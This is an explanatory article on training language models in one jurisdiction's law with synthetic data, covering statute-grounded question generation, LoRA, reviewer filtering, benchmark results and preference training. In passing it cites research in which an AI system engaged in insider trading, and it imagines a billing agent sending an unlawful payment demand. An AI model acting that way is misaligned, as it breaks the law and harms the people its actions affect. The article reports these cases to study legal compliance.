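# Using synthetic data to teach language models the law of a particular jurisdiction

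## What it means to teach a model one country's law

Developers train large language models to predict text, using writing from many countries together. But each jurisdiction, a territory or legal order such as Germany, California or the European Union, has its own legal norms, which are binding rules that require, forbid, permit or attach consequences to conduct. Developers who want a model to follow one jurisdiction's norms often lack enough suitable training examples written by people, so they have another model write them. These examples are usually called synthetic data.

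The law can treat the same purchase differently from one jurisdiction to another. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can keep Chinese, Californian and German law apart, gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may be valid only if the minor's guardian ratifies it. In California it may be voidable, meaning the minor can choose to undo it. In Germany it may need the agreement of the minor's legal representative, normally the parents, beforehand or afterwards. The statutes support all three summaries, but they also contain exceptions that could change the answer.

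Under the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020), a minor aged eight or above has limited capacity to contract, and a contract the minor makes is valid if the guardian consents to it or ratifies it. The seller may ask the guardian to ratify the contract, and if the guardian doesn't reply within 30 days, that counts as refusal. But a contract that suits the minor's age and intelligence is valid without anyone's consent, and an ordinary, cheap membership might well qualify. Minors aged 16 or over who live mainly on their own earnings have full capacity.

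German law is partly similar. Under the *German Civil Code*, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation of the August 2021 text, minors have limited capacity from the age of seven and need their parents' consent before the contract or approval after it. If the seller demands an answer, the parents have two weeks to approve, after which silence counts as refusal. The "pocket money" rule of section 110 makes a contract effective from the outset if the minor performs it with money that the parents provided for that purpose or for free use. This is narrower than a general exception for purchases that suit the buyer's age, which German law lacks. The European Consumer Centre Germany, an advice service, explains in *Contracts with minors* that the rule does not cover a subscription with regular payments. A monthly membership therefore needs the parents' agreement, while a membership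 that the minor pays for at once, out of pocket money, may not.

California, by contrast, lets a minor contract in the same manner as an adult, subject to a power to disaffirm, or cancel, the contract (section 6700 in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*). In the same edition, section 6710 extends that power until majority and for a reasonable time afterwards. Section 6712 makes an exception for necessities, but only for minors who are not in the care of a parent or guardian able to provide for them, and an online membership would hardly count as a necessity anyway. Minors cannot make a few kinds of contract at all. Justia's *2010 California Code, Family Code, Chapter 1. Capacity To Contract* includes among these contracts about personal property outside the minor's immediate possession or control, which leaves some room for argument about digital goods.

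If the seller writes to the parents and they never reply, the Chinese and German contracts fail unless an exception applies, while the Californian contract stands until the minor cancels it. A model that blends the three systems could give a fluent answer based on a real statute that is still wrong for the person who asked.

### Three different aims

"Teaching a model German law" can mean at least three things: that the model knows the content of the law, that it picks the right law for a user's situation, or that it follows the law when it performs a task. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others, and each requires different training data.

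The most familiar aim is knowledge of the law. Once told that German law governs, the model has to state what section 108 requires and apply it to the facts. The natural training material is statutes, judgments and legal commentary, followed by questions whose answers rest on those texts. Existing benchmarks mostly test this kind of knowledge. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of legal models and their data, sorts the tasks of ten benchmarks into seven capabilities, including arithmetic, classification, reasoning and retrieval. The seven don't include choosing the governing law or acting lawfully.

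However, users often do not name the governing law. The 16-year-old may live in Munich, while the seller may keep its office and servers in California. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) list several places whose law could be relevant to an AI system: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects are. They point to conflict of laws, the body of rules lawyers use to settle such questions, and note that it is unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide for an AI system. Training data for this aim would repeat the same story with different locations and contract terms, so that the governing law changes but the other facts do not. It would also need stories with no location, where a good response asks for one or states its assumption. A set of questions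 that all fall under German law cannot teach this, because a student could score perfectly by assuming Germany every time. The legal system a model assumes when the user names none is its jurisdictional default.

A model also needs to act lawfully when nobody asks a legal question, as is the case in most tasks. Kolt and colleagues give the examples of marketing a product without making fraudulent claims and building a website without infringing copyright. In the membership case, an AI agent that handles the seller's billing might explain section 108 perfectly when asked, and then send another payment demand to parents who have already refused their approval and owe nothing. Suitable training data would consist of ordinary tasks in which the better response completes the work lawfully or stops to check, and the worse response does neither. Kolt and colleagues treat legal understanding as a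 prerequisite for compliance, but they also cite research in which an AI system engaged in insider trading, and they observe that few evaluations measure compliance.

### How the examples change a model

Developers of legal models usually start with a general model and often continue its training on raw legal text. Hou and colleagues report that training on legal text alone can cause "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of the model's earlier general abilities, so many developers mix in general text. This stage exposes the model to more law but does not show it how to answer a parent with an unpaid bill.

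For that, developers use supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. With synthetic data, two models take part. The generator writes the examples and the student trains on them. A developer might give the generator sections 106 to 110 of the German code and have it write a question from a father in Cologne about his daughter's monthly membership, together with an answer explaining that he owes nothing if he refuses approval. The student then goes through the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token in the given answer more likely. For a question x and an answer y of T tokens, training lowers the loss

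L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

where p is the probability that the student assigns. The formula refers to the given answer and to nothing outside it. If the generator has written that German parents have two weeks to respond, the loss falls as the student comes to reproduce "two weeks". If the generator has slipped in the Chinese period of 30 days, the loss falls in just the same way as the student learns the mistake.

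Adjusting every weight takes a great deal of memory, even though most of the legal models in the survey by Hou and colleagues are of modest size, between 6 and 13 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues published in 2022, is a cheaper way to do the same kind of training. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it, so that the model in effect uses

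W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is the rank r. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. The price is that the correction can take only a restricted form, which is often sufficient for adapting a model to a narrower task.

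The corrections are small enough to store separately, so a developer could in principle keep one general model and switch between a correction for German law and one for Californian law, though the system would still have to work out which to use. Yang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune small models, and LawGPT_zh, a Chinese legal model in the survey, was also fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training but doesn't affect whether the examples are correct.

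### Why the examples come from models

One reason to use a generator is that legal material is scarce in most languages. Of the 20 legal models that Hou and colleagues tabulate, 13 are Chinese, six are English and one is French. Their table of legal text collections for pre-training has four in Chinese, four in English and one in Korean. These counts overstate how well English-speaking countries are served, because many jurisdictions share the language. The sources for InLegalLLaMA, a model for Indian law, include decisions of the Supreme Courts of both India and the United Kingdom. Text from another country may help a model with legal English in general, but it does not necessarily teach the law of the user's country.

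Chinese developers also use synthetic examples, even though they have large collections of statutes and judgments, so scarcity of text cannot be the whole explanation. They lack good material in the form that fine-tuning requires, which is a realistic question with a reliable answer. Judgments are long and follow their own conventions. Hou and colleagues also found that about 10% of Chinese case documents have errors in the standard phrases that separate their parts, so software that splits the documents at those phrases often produces fragments.

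Public legal forums contain questions and answers, but the writers and host sites may hold rights in the text, and a post about a divorce or a dismissal can identify the person behind it. Case files raise a more serious privacy problem, and Hou and colleagues report that courts tend to be conservative about releasing documents for fear of leaks. A generator can invent a person, such as a father in Cologne, but a developer who feeds it real posts as raw material still faces both the rights and privacy problems.

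The remaining alternative is to pay lawyers to write the examples, which is expensive. Even checking examples is laborious. Yang and colleagues had a model draft their questions, then had two legally trained reviewers check each one independently. The 6,149 questions they kept required more than 12,000 separate readings, not counting rejected drafts or disputes between reviewers. Lawyers who also had to write the questions would have needed more time.

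These pressures have made synthetic data the normal choice. In their survey, Hou and colleagues conclude that general models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced most of the data in the fine-tuning sets for legal models. Developers usually gave the generating model material from older datasets, consultation websites, case documents, exams or question-and-answer sites. Several also supplied the relevant statutes, to reduce invented law. The conclusion calls for some caution because Hou and colleagues give no percentage, and they found no mention of the sources for five of the 15 models or model families in their table of fine-tuning data. The survey also describes models released between 2023 and 2024. But the practice is clearly widespread, and some datasets have been reused. The developers of LexiLaw, another Chinese model, used the fine-tuning data of both LawGPT_zh and Lawyer LLaMA. Hou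 and colleagues add that the field has no widely adopted measure of the quality of such data, which is a serious gap when one dataset can affect several models.

### Why an AI system should follow law at all

Kolt and colleagues argue that law should guide an AI system's conduct. They call this legal alignment, the study of how to design AI systems that operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. It is distinct from regulating the companies that build or use AI. In one version of the proposal, an AI system would follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, even if those rules don't formally apply to software.

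Their main argument is about legitimacy. AI companies largely decide how their models should behave, in documents they write themselves with little public involvement. In a democracy under the rule of law, legislation comes from a process that citizens can watch, influence and reverse. Law is also more detailed, because courts have had to apply it to actual disputes, whereas a company's instruction to "uphold fairness" may come with only a few examples. And legislatures amend the law, so it changes with the society that made it. If legitimacy is the reason to follow law, it is also a reason to follow local law, since a parent in Cologne has had some say, however indirect, in the German Civil Code but none in the California Family Code.

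The same argument is weaker where law has no such origin, which is part of the standing objection to legal alignment that law can be unjust, incomplete or disputed. Kolt and colleagues accept much of this objection. They describe legal compliance as necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI, and hold that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less certain about, for example, a tax law that harms a minority with too little political power to change it. A system that chose which laws to obey could erode the rule of law, and they suggest international human rights as one possible standard for such cases. That helps with the worst laws, but somebody still has to decide when the standard overrides a domestic statute. If the developer decides, it regains some of the private discretion that legal alignment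 was supposed to reduce.

The more common difficulty is that laws are incomplete, as the membership contract shows. The Chinese code exempts purchases appropriate to a minor's "age and intelligence", but that provision sets no price, so two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a particular membership qualifies. Kolt and colleagues reply that all rules written in natural language have this problem, including company instructions, and that legal systems at least have precedent and established methods of interpretation to deal with it. The comparison is fair, but it also means that a developer who wants a student model to follow Chinese law here needs examples that weigh the price, the buyer and the kind of membership. An example that simply declares the contract invalid would teach a firmer rule than the one in the code.

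## Turning statutes into questions and answers

Statutes are a natural starting point for creating training examples because they are public and binding, and anyone can check an answer against their wording. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used German statutes to train two small models, partly to avoid the licensing and privacy problems of questions taken from legal forums. They published the prompts they used to write and filter the examples, so readers can follow a single provision from the statute book into the training data.

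### From a provision to a training example

Bashir and colleagues stored each section of Germany's Civil Code (BGB), Criminal Code, Social Code and Basic Law (the constitution) as a record with three fields: the law's abbreviation, the section number and the German text. Every generated answer is therefore tied to one fixed piece of text, and researchers can hold out whole sections for testing.

For each record, GPT-4 received the section's text and wrote questions and answers in German. This is statute-grounded generation, in which every answer must be based on the supplied text. Each answer also had to name the law and the section, and the prompts ruled out case law, commentary and other statutes unless the section contained them.

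Bashir and colleagues compared two ways of turning statutes into questions and answers. The simple method uses a single prompt to generate whatever questions a section of a statute naturally raises. The graded method uses four prompts to generate four levels of question, from a plain reading of the text to a case that needs several provisions.

The paper's example is section 857 of the German Civil Code, which provides in one short sentence that possession passes to the heir. The rule is needed because possession in German law ordinarily depends on actual control of a thing, and an heir who lives in another city has no such control over the contents of the dead person's flat. From this section, the simple method produced a question about which provision governs the inheritability of possession, with the answer "BGB § 857". A student could learn that pair without learning what the section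 does.

The graded questions are more demanding. At Level 1, the question is what happens to a person's possession after death. Level 2 questions are phrased as a client would phrase them and must not mention the law, so the student has to get from everyday words to the right section. In the example, the sole heir of a deceased brother asks whether they have to wait for court proceedings before accessing his belongings. They do not, because possession has already passed to them. Level 3 questions are short stories that avoid the statute's wording. In the example, a tenant dies, the heir cannot travel for a few days, and an acquaintance removes valuables from the locked flat, arguing that the heir does not possess them yet. The correct answer is that the heir already possessed them when they were taken.

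For Level 4, the generator receives two or more sections and must write a case that needs them all, or produce nothing. The published example combines section 857 with two provisions on marriage. Section 1362 presumes, for the benefit of creditors, that movable things in the spouses' possession belong to the spouse who owes the debt. Section 1384 fixes the date for calculating accrued gains, the growth in each spouse's wealth during the marriage, which they share out when they divorce. In the example, a couple has been separated for months and a divorce petition is pending. A creditor of one spouse seizes goods in the other spouse's flat. The debtor then dies, and the heir demands the estate's belongings. The question is which provisions govern possession, the presumption of ownership and the date for the accrued gains. The answer lists the three sections with a line on each.

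The levels describe what the prompts requested, and Bashir and colleagues did not measure whether the questions became harder. The Level 4 example is a reason for doubt, because the simple method also produced questions about "which provisions govern". Developers can also estimate difficulty from features of the text. Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), for example, ordered real and synthetic legal training data by measures such as document length and the density of legal concepts. *Autodata* (2026), which describes AI agents that create training data, instead defines difficulty by how well a model scores. For law, the generator is prompted to treat a document as a source of law, invent a new dispute under the same principles, and aim for questions on which a leading model would earn only 30–60% of the marks. The marking scheme favors correct application of the law over an exact citation of the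 source. Defining difficulty by scores is better for this purpose, although a model can also score poorly because a question is confused.

### What the reviewer model removed

GPT-4 also served as the reviewer model, which checks generated examples and discards those it judges faulty. It received the statutory text and the question-answer pairs written from it, and gave each pair a yes or no with a one-sentence reason. A pair passed if the question was answerable from the text, the text fully supported the answer, and the pair did not duplicate another. The reviewer could not correct pairs, so one wrong detail in an answer meant discarding the whole pair.

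| Level | Candidates | Kept | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (content of the section) | 12,048 | 9,993 | 17% |
| 2 (client's words) | 12,194 | 8,986 | 26% |
| 3 (scenario) | 7,094 | 4,485 | 37% |
| 4 (several provisions) | 441 | 441 | 0% |
| Total | 31,777 | 23,905 | 25% |

Scenarios had the highest rejection rate by a clear margin. Bashir and colleagues write that rejections were concentrated in Levels 1 and 2, where repetitive paraphrases are most common, but those levels supplied three quarters of the candidates and only two thirds of the rejected pairs. The study does not give the reviewer's reasons, but a likely one is that a realistic story can lead to conclusions that the section does not state. Even the published Level 2 answer draws such a conclusion. It assures the heir that there is no need to wait for proceedings, though Section 857 does not mention courts. The inference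 is sensible, but the reviewer was told to be "strict and literal" and to reject anything not explicitly stated. Applied consistently, those instructions would remove some of the examples that best teach a student to apply a rule.

Level 4's perfect record is also odd. The published reviewer prompt supplies a single clause of the Civil Code and treats everything outside it as hallucination, so an answer that draws on three sections should fail. Bashir and colleagues must have adapted the prompt for this level, or the check did not work as described. Either way, the 441 acceptances are little evidence of the quality of the most complex examples. The same model also wrote and checked the pairs, so it could have misread German law when writing a pair and missed the error when checking it.

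### The scores

Bashir and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two student models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Each run made seven passes through the data and took nine to ten hours on a single graphics processor. Two of the four test sets covered the Civil Code, with 715 open and 1,845 multiple-choice questions. The other two, with 732 open and 1,315 multiple-choice questions, came from the German part of LegalMC4, a collection of legal documents from the web that includes court decisions and administrative papers. GPT-4.1 served as the LLM judge, a model that grades another model's answers, and marked the open answers for factual correctness. All scores are percentages.

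| Model and training data | Web documents, open | Civil Code, open | Web documents, multiple choice | Civil Code, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no legal training | 43.0 | 39.2 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| Llama, simple data | 35.4 | 37.6 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama, graded data | 55.4 | 59.2 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| Gemma, no legal training | 38.7 | 36.8 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemma, simple data | 41.8 | 46.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
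| Gemma, graded data | 54.5 | 76.4 | 71.2 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.1 | 62.7 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 | 77.2 | 74.7 | 72.0 | 78.8 |

The simple data lowered Llama's score on open questions about web documents by 7.6 points, or about 56 questions. The graded data raised both students' scores on all four tests, most of all on open questions about the Civil Code, where Gemma's score doubled. Neither student lost much general ability. The largest drop was 1.7 points, for Llama on a German translation of a science test.

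It is less clear why the graded data worked better. Bashir and colleagues credit the four levels with making the data diverse and the reviewer with making them accurate. But they filtered only the graded data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the levels from that of the filter. The graded set was also about 50% larger, with 23,905 pairs against 15,734. And the published prompt for the simple method describes the generator as a lawyer qualified in the other three bodies of law but doesn't mention the Civil Code, which two of the tests cover. A cleaner experiment would compare filtered and unfiltered versions of both kinds of data, using equal numbers of pairs for training.

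The number of training questions alone can affect accuracy, even when people write them. Shao, in *Semantic Specialization of Legal LLMs via Large-Scale Fine-Tuning on Jurisdictional MCQs*, trained a Mandarin model on questions from Taiwanese legal exams and preparatory materials. Training on 5,000 questions barely changed its accuracy on a separate set of 472 law questions, from 40.7% to 40.1%, but training on 70,000 raised it to 48.6%. On the 300-question 2023 bar exam, the score fell from 48.6% to 45.7% with the smaller training set, then rose to 51.4% with the larger one, though the fall was only about nine answers and the rise about 17. The larger training set also lowered the model's score on engineering questions by about four points. So Llama's decline after the simple training need not mean that the synthetic answers were wrong.

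### What the students learned

Bashir and colleagues split the Civil Code by section, so that no section used for a test question appeared in the training data. Gemma's gain of almost 40 points is therefore very unlikely to come from learning those sections during fine-tuning. Gemma may have known them already, since the code is widely available on the web and general models train on web text. In that case, the examples taught it to use what it knew. Neighbouring sections in the training data may also have taught it some general civil law.

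Another possibility is that the test questions came with the text of the section. Bashir and colleagues show a supplied passage only for the web documents and do not say whether the Civil Code questions had one. They also do not say who or what wrote the test questions and reference answers. They state that they did not use the graded training data to build the tests. However, if GPT-4 wrote the tests from similar prompts, the reference answers would share the form of the training answers, and a student model could score higher by learning that form.

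The multiple-choice results suggest that form was a large part of the gain. A model gets no credit for style when it picks from given options, and the graded data raised Gemma's score on multiple-choice Civil Code questions by only 8.1 points. That removed about 25% of its errors, compared with about 63% on the open questions. The simple data raised Gemma's open score by 9.8 points but changed its multiple-choice score by only 0.1. This is hard to explain as better knowledge of the law, even though the two formats test different things and a model may recognise a right answer long before it can produce one.

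The comparison with GPT-5 supports this. After the graded training, Gemma beat GPT-5 on open Civil Code questions by 1.7 points, or about 12 questions. It still trailed GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions about the same code, and by more than 22 points on open questions about web documents. Bashir and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably lowered its scores. Even so, Gemma is a small model and overtook GPT-5 on only one test, so it probably learned something particular to that test.

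Other work confirms that models pick up answer formats readily. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model trained partly on Russian synthetic data, describes training answers that gave people's ages along with their dates of birth and death. The model then added dates that nobody had requested. Prompts could also change whether an answer was right. When asked how long crows incubate their eggs, the model gave the number of eggs, but after two short sample questions and answers it gave the correct 18 to 19 days, so it already had the fact. A similar control for the German results would be to give the untrained Gemma two or three sample answers in the prompt and measure how much of the 40 points appears without any training.

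Citing the law in answers can also affect scores. Every graded answer names a section, which may raise its score when the judge's reference answer names one too. *LegalMidm* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a South Korean study, trained a model on the same synthetic material in three formats. The model answered 64% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the data contained no legal references, 56% when the references were in the answers, and 65% when they were in the questions. On open questions, putting legal references in the training answers increased the overlap with the wording of the reference answers but lowered the LLM judge's score. The multiple-choice test had only 100 questions, so the eight-point drop could be partly chance, but it is as large as Gemma's gain on the multiple-choice Civil Code test.

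The questions on web documents mainly test reading. In the published example, the model receives a passage stating that landlords could not terminate leases solely over rent unpaid between April and June 2020 because of the pandemic. The question is which rules apply to termination during the pandemic, and the answer restates the passage. The model doesn't need any German law in its weights to answer. It needs to find the relevant sentence and keep to it, which statute-only training rewards. This skill is valuable in a system that retrieves the law before answering, and it may account for most of the gains of 12.4 and 15.8 points on these open questions.

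The judge's preferences are the hardest cause to assess, because the appendices do not include its instructions, and LLM judges can score some styles higher for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The published results do not show exactly how much each cause contributed to the gain. The four multiple-choice gains, between 4.2 and 8.1 points, are probably a better guide to how much the students' legal ability improved than the 40-point gain on the open test.

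### Law that the statute does not contain

The statute-only rule makes answers checkable, but German lawyers do not decide cases from isolated sections. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps that German law students learn: name the norm, define its elements, apply each element to the facts, and state the result. The published Level 3 answer about the locked flat names the norm and states the result, but includes little definition or application. It could not define possession from section 857, because the rule that possession arises from actual control is elsewhere in the code. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent writing can hide a missing application step. In their tests of 2026 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 points out of 100 on short doctrinal questions and 62 on full exam cases, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 73 to 45. The marking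 schemes differ, so the gaps are approximate, but a model that does well on short questions will not necessarily do well on whole cases.

The Level 3 answer also omits what would matter most to the heir, which is whether the valuables can be recovered if the acquaintance has sold them to somebody who honestly believed the sale was proper. Under section 932 in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, a buyer in good faith can become the owner of something the seller did not own. Section 935 excludes this for things stolen from or otherwise lost to the owner, apart from money and a few other cases. Because the heir already counts as the possessor, the removal from the flat is such a loss, and the heir can normally recover the goods. Section 857 matters in practice largely because of this connection, but a generator given only that section is not allowed to make it.

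The Level 4 example has more serious problems. The first part of its answer, that possession passes to the heir, is true only of possession the dead spouse still had, and the seized goods were in the other spouse's flat. The second part gives the presumption in favour of the creditor and its exception, which applies when the spouses live apart and the goods are with the spouse who does not owe the debt. The story fits this exception, so the creditor cannot rely on the presumption, but the answer leaves out this conclusion.

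The third part gives the date when the divorce petition became pending, which is correct for an ordinary divorce, as the European e-Justice Portal confirms. But in the story, death ended the marriage before any divorce, and section 1384 is a rule about divorce. Omnilex's *Zugewinnausgleichsanspruch* (2014), a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, describes the version in force since 2009 that way.

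In 1987 the same court had considered a spouse's death during divorce proceedings, in a judgment available from Haufe. The husband had petitioned for divorce and died about nine months later, and his widow wanted information about his assets on the earlier date. After a death, the law normally deals with accrued gains through the surviving spouse's inheritance. A survivor who inherits nothing can claim a calculated share under section 1371(2), but that provision does not include section 1384 among the rules it applies. Both lower courts had followed this wording and used the date of death. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the legislature had overlooked this situation and that the purpose of section 1384, to prevent a spouse from hiding or reducing assets once divorce is in prospect, applied here too. It therefore applied the section by analogy, provided the divorce would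 have succeeded. Nobody had established whether it would have, so the court sent the case back.

The date in the example answer may thus be right, but only if the divorce would have succeeded, a condition the answer leaves out. The couple had been separated "for months", while German law normally requires a year of separation. If the divorce would have failed, the date of death applies, assuming a calculation is needed at all. The same facts can also determine who inherits. *Erbrecht Vorlesung 3* (Kesseler, 2014) gives law students a similar case, in which a wife dies in a boating accident before the court has ruled on her divorce petition. It begins with whether the husband inherits, which section 1933 can exclude if the conditions for divorce were met and the dead spouse had petitioned for it or agreed to it. The generator's input included neither section 1933 nor section 1371, and a reviewer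 restricted to the same text wouldn't see them either. A student model trained on this pair learns to apply a divorce rule to a death without checking whether the rule applies.

General clauses, which are so broad that their content comes mostly from decided cases, cause a related difficulty. Examples in the Civil Code are section 242, on performance in good faith, and section 138, on transactions that offend common decency (Gesetze im Internet, the government's website for federal law). A generator given only section 242 can explain that people must perform their obligations in good faith, but not how courts have interpreted that duty. Good faith can even affect the date in the Level 4 example. According to the family-law journal Familienrecht kompakt (2019), a court may depart from the date in section 1384 if relying on it would be an abuse of rights. Some rules exist in case law before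 they appear in a statute. A 1990 judgment, also available from Haufe, refers to the courts' practice of settling transfers between spouses under the doctrine that the basis of a transaction has collapsed. Parliament added that doctrine to the Civil Code, as section 313, only in 2002.

Developers can give the generator more than statutes. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of legal models, used a model to write reasoning examples from academic papers, authoritative commentaries and textbooks, because such works often leave the steps of an argument implicit. These sources could supply the definitions and exceptions that statute-only data lack, but publishers may own the commentaries, commentators disagree, and a reviewer no longer has one binding text to check against. A more modest step would be to add linked provisions to the input. If the generator had been given section 1371 along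 with section 1384, it might have detected the problem.

### Projects in other countries

Al-Qaesm, Hendi and Tantour (2024), in *ALKAFI-LLAMA3*, used the same basic method with fewer resources to build a model for Palestinian law. They had found that general models tended to answer from the laws of other Arab countries. They collected 1,277 legal texts from the official gazette and had ChatGPT and Gemma write questions in a layperson's words, with answers that begin by naming the article. This produced 243,841 records, about ten times as many as in the German study. The student model was a one-billion-weight version of Llama, small enough to train in ten days on an ordinary desktop computer.

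Al-Qaesm and colleagues included repealed laws to enlarge the dataset and expose the student to more Palestinian legal language. Each record contains the article on which the answer rests, so the student mainly practises reading, which makes including repealed laws less dangerous than if it had to answer from memory. But a system that retrieved a repealed article would still produce a confident and outdated answer. The evaluation was limited, with no benchmark score and no comparison with the untrained model. The reported loss on held-back data fell to 0.31, which measures how closely the student imitates the generator's answers. A legal expert also asked the student different types of questions. With the relevant article in the prompt, it correctly answered that a doctor may not discuss a patient's condition after treatment ends, but it had trouble with calculations.

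The Vietnamese team of Ngo and Nguyen worked from test questions instead of a fixed set of statutes. Their paper, *MinLegal at VLSP2025-LegalSLM*, describes an entry to a competition for models of up to four billion weights. They showed Gemini 2.5 Flash five sample questions at a time and had it propose an area of law, search the web for relevant provisions and cases, and then write new examples. From 440 public test questions, they produced 3,537 more, which people checked by hand. Web search can bring in current law and court practice that a stored statute lacks, but the examples no longer share a known source that a later reader could check them against.

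Ngo and Nguyen's trained model averaged 85.2% on the public test, but that score means little because they had used the public questions as samples for the generator, to choose between versions of the model, and finally as training data. The model scored 79.5% on the competition's private test, which earned second place. This score is more informative, but it does not show what the synthetic examples contributed, because Ngo and Nguyen report no comparison with a model trained without them.

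The Korean project had better tests. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole statutes and asked for questions, answers and supporting references, then used a simple text search to discard any pair whose reference did not appear in the source. The search catches invented references, but it misses answers that are not supported by the real provisions they cite. For evaluation, they set aside 100 examples per task from datasets that lawyers and law graduates had helped to write, so GPT-4o did not determine the form of the test answers.

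*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes an effort to fill gaps in a model's knowledge of Russian law. Before the legal work, the model could correctly reproduce a provision from its article number in only 6% of cases. Its developers collected legal codes, removed repealed acts, checked the citations in generated text, and tested each kind of data separately in small training runs. Synthetic questions and the primary legal texts helped most consistently, while script-generated rewrites of the statutes did not, so the developers dropped them. In a small run, the legal texts and generated data together raised the score on an expert law test by five points. This is close to the multiple-choice gains in the German study, though here the training included the law itself as well as questions about it.

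## Training on pairs of better and worse responses to local rules

The billing agent in the membership case has to notice by itself that a legal norm applies, and then warn the user, decline, or simply do the work. Questions and answers written from statutes do little to teach this. Many different wordings would be acceptable, so one fixed answer is a poor target, but a developer can often say which of two responses is better. Preference training uses these judgements. Each example contains a request with a better and a worse response, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.

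*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on more than 100,000 such pairs. It reports that they help most where the criteria are "discriminative rather than enumerable", meaning that it is easier to tell a good response from a bad one than to list everything a good one must contain. Deciding when to warn is such a task. Pairs are less useful for teaching the two-week period for German parents to approve a contract, since a developer can simply state it.

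### The loss for one pair

The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. For a request Q, a better ("positive") response R_p and a worse ("negative") response R_n, training lowers the loss

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(R_p | Q) / π_ref(R_p | Q)] − β log [π_θ(R_n | Q) / π_ref(R_n | Q)] )

averaged over all pairs. Here π_θ(R | Q) is the probability that the student, with its current weights θ, assigns to the whole response R. The reference probability π_ref(R | Q) comes from a frozen copy of the student from before this training, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely a response has become. β is a positive number that sets how much a given change counts. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

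That value represents the probability that a judge would prefer the better response. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives the derivation, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. In DPO, the reward is β times the logarithm of the fraction, plus a term that is the same for both responses and so cancels out.

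Suppose a seller in Munich asks for a second payment reminder to parents who have refused to approve their son's monthly membership. The better response explains that the parents owe nothing and offers to write a cancellation notice. The worse response is a polite reminder with a deadline. Before training, the reminder is more likely because the seller asked for it. In invented figures, the log probability is −90 for the reminder and −120 for the better response. The student and the frozen copy are still identical, so both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. After some training, the log probability of the better response has risen to −100 and that of the reminder has fallen to −110. The difference between these changes, +20 and −20, is 40, which becomes 0.4 when multiplied by β = 0.01. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, the loss has fallen to about 0.51.

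The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would be the same if the better response had fallen by 5 and the reminder by 45. DPO therefore doesn't guarantee that the better response becomes more likely. If a developer swaps the two labels, the student learns to send the reminder.

The lesson a pair can teach depends on the error in the worse response. If only one response warns the seller, the student learns something about when to warn. If both warn, but one states that the parents have two weeks to approve and the other states 30 days, the texts are almost identical and training acts mainly on the words for the period.

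### Guidelines, requests and pairs in SafeWorld

*SAFEWORLD* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of pair to train a student on customs and laws from around the world. It started from guidelines, which are short statements of a custom or law. GPT-4-turbo drafted 100 for each of the 50 most populous countries, then proposed regional and ethnic variations. Command-R, which can search the web, and GPT-4 both checked whether each guideline was "well-known" in the country, which is a weaker test than whether a law is in force and correctly stated.

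Three annotators from the relevant country then reviewed each custom. The abstract describes the laws as human-verified too, but according to the appendix, the budget did not cover human review of the laws. Yin and colleagues relied on the machine check for these, which correlated at 0.92 with human judgement in a pilot of 50 examples, so some of the generator's legal errors may have survived. The finished collection has 7,447 customs and 6,652 laws.

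GPT-4-turbo turned the guidelines into everyday requests of four types, each with its own proper response.

| Type | Situation | Expected response | Test questions (customs / laws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecificAnswer | Breaks a guideline of a particular place | Identify the guideline and warn | 322 / 319 |
| CompreAnswer | Names no place, but would break guidelines in some | Cover representative places where it is a problem | 286 / 291 |
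| RefuseToAnswer | Compares groups' rules or imposes one group's on another | Decline | 218 / 190 |
| DoAnswer | Follows the guidelines | Help without a warning | 357 / 367 |

For the first type, the prompts about laws did not allow questions about whether the behaviour was legal, so the student has to notice the rule without being asked about it, as the billing agent must. DoAnswer questions test for the opposite fault of warning too often, and a model that warned everybody would fail all of them.

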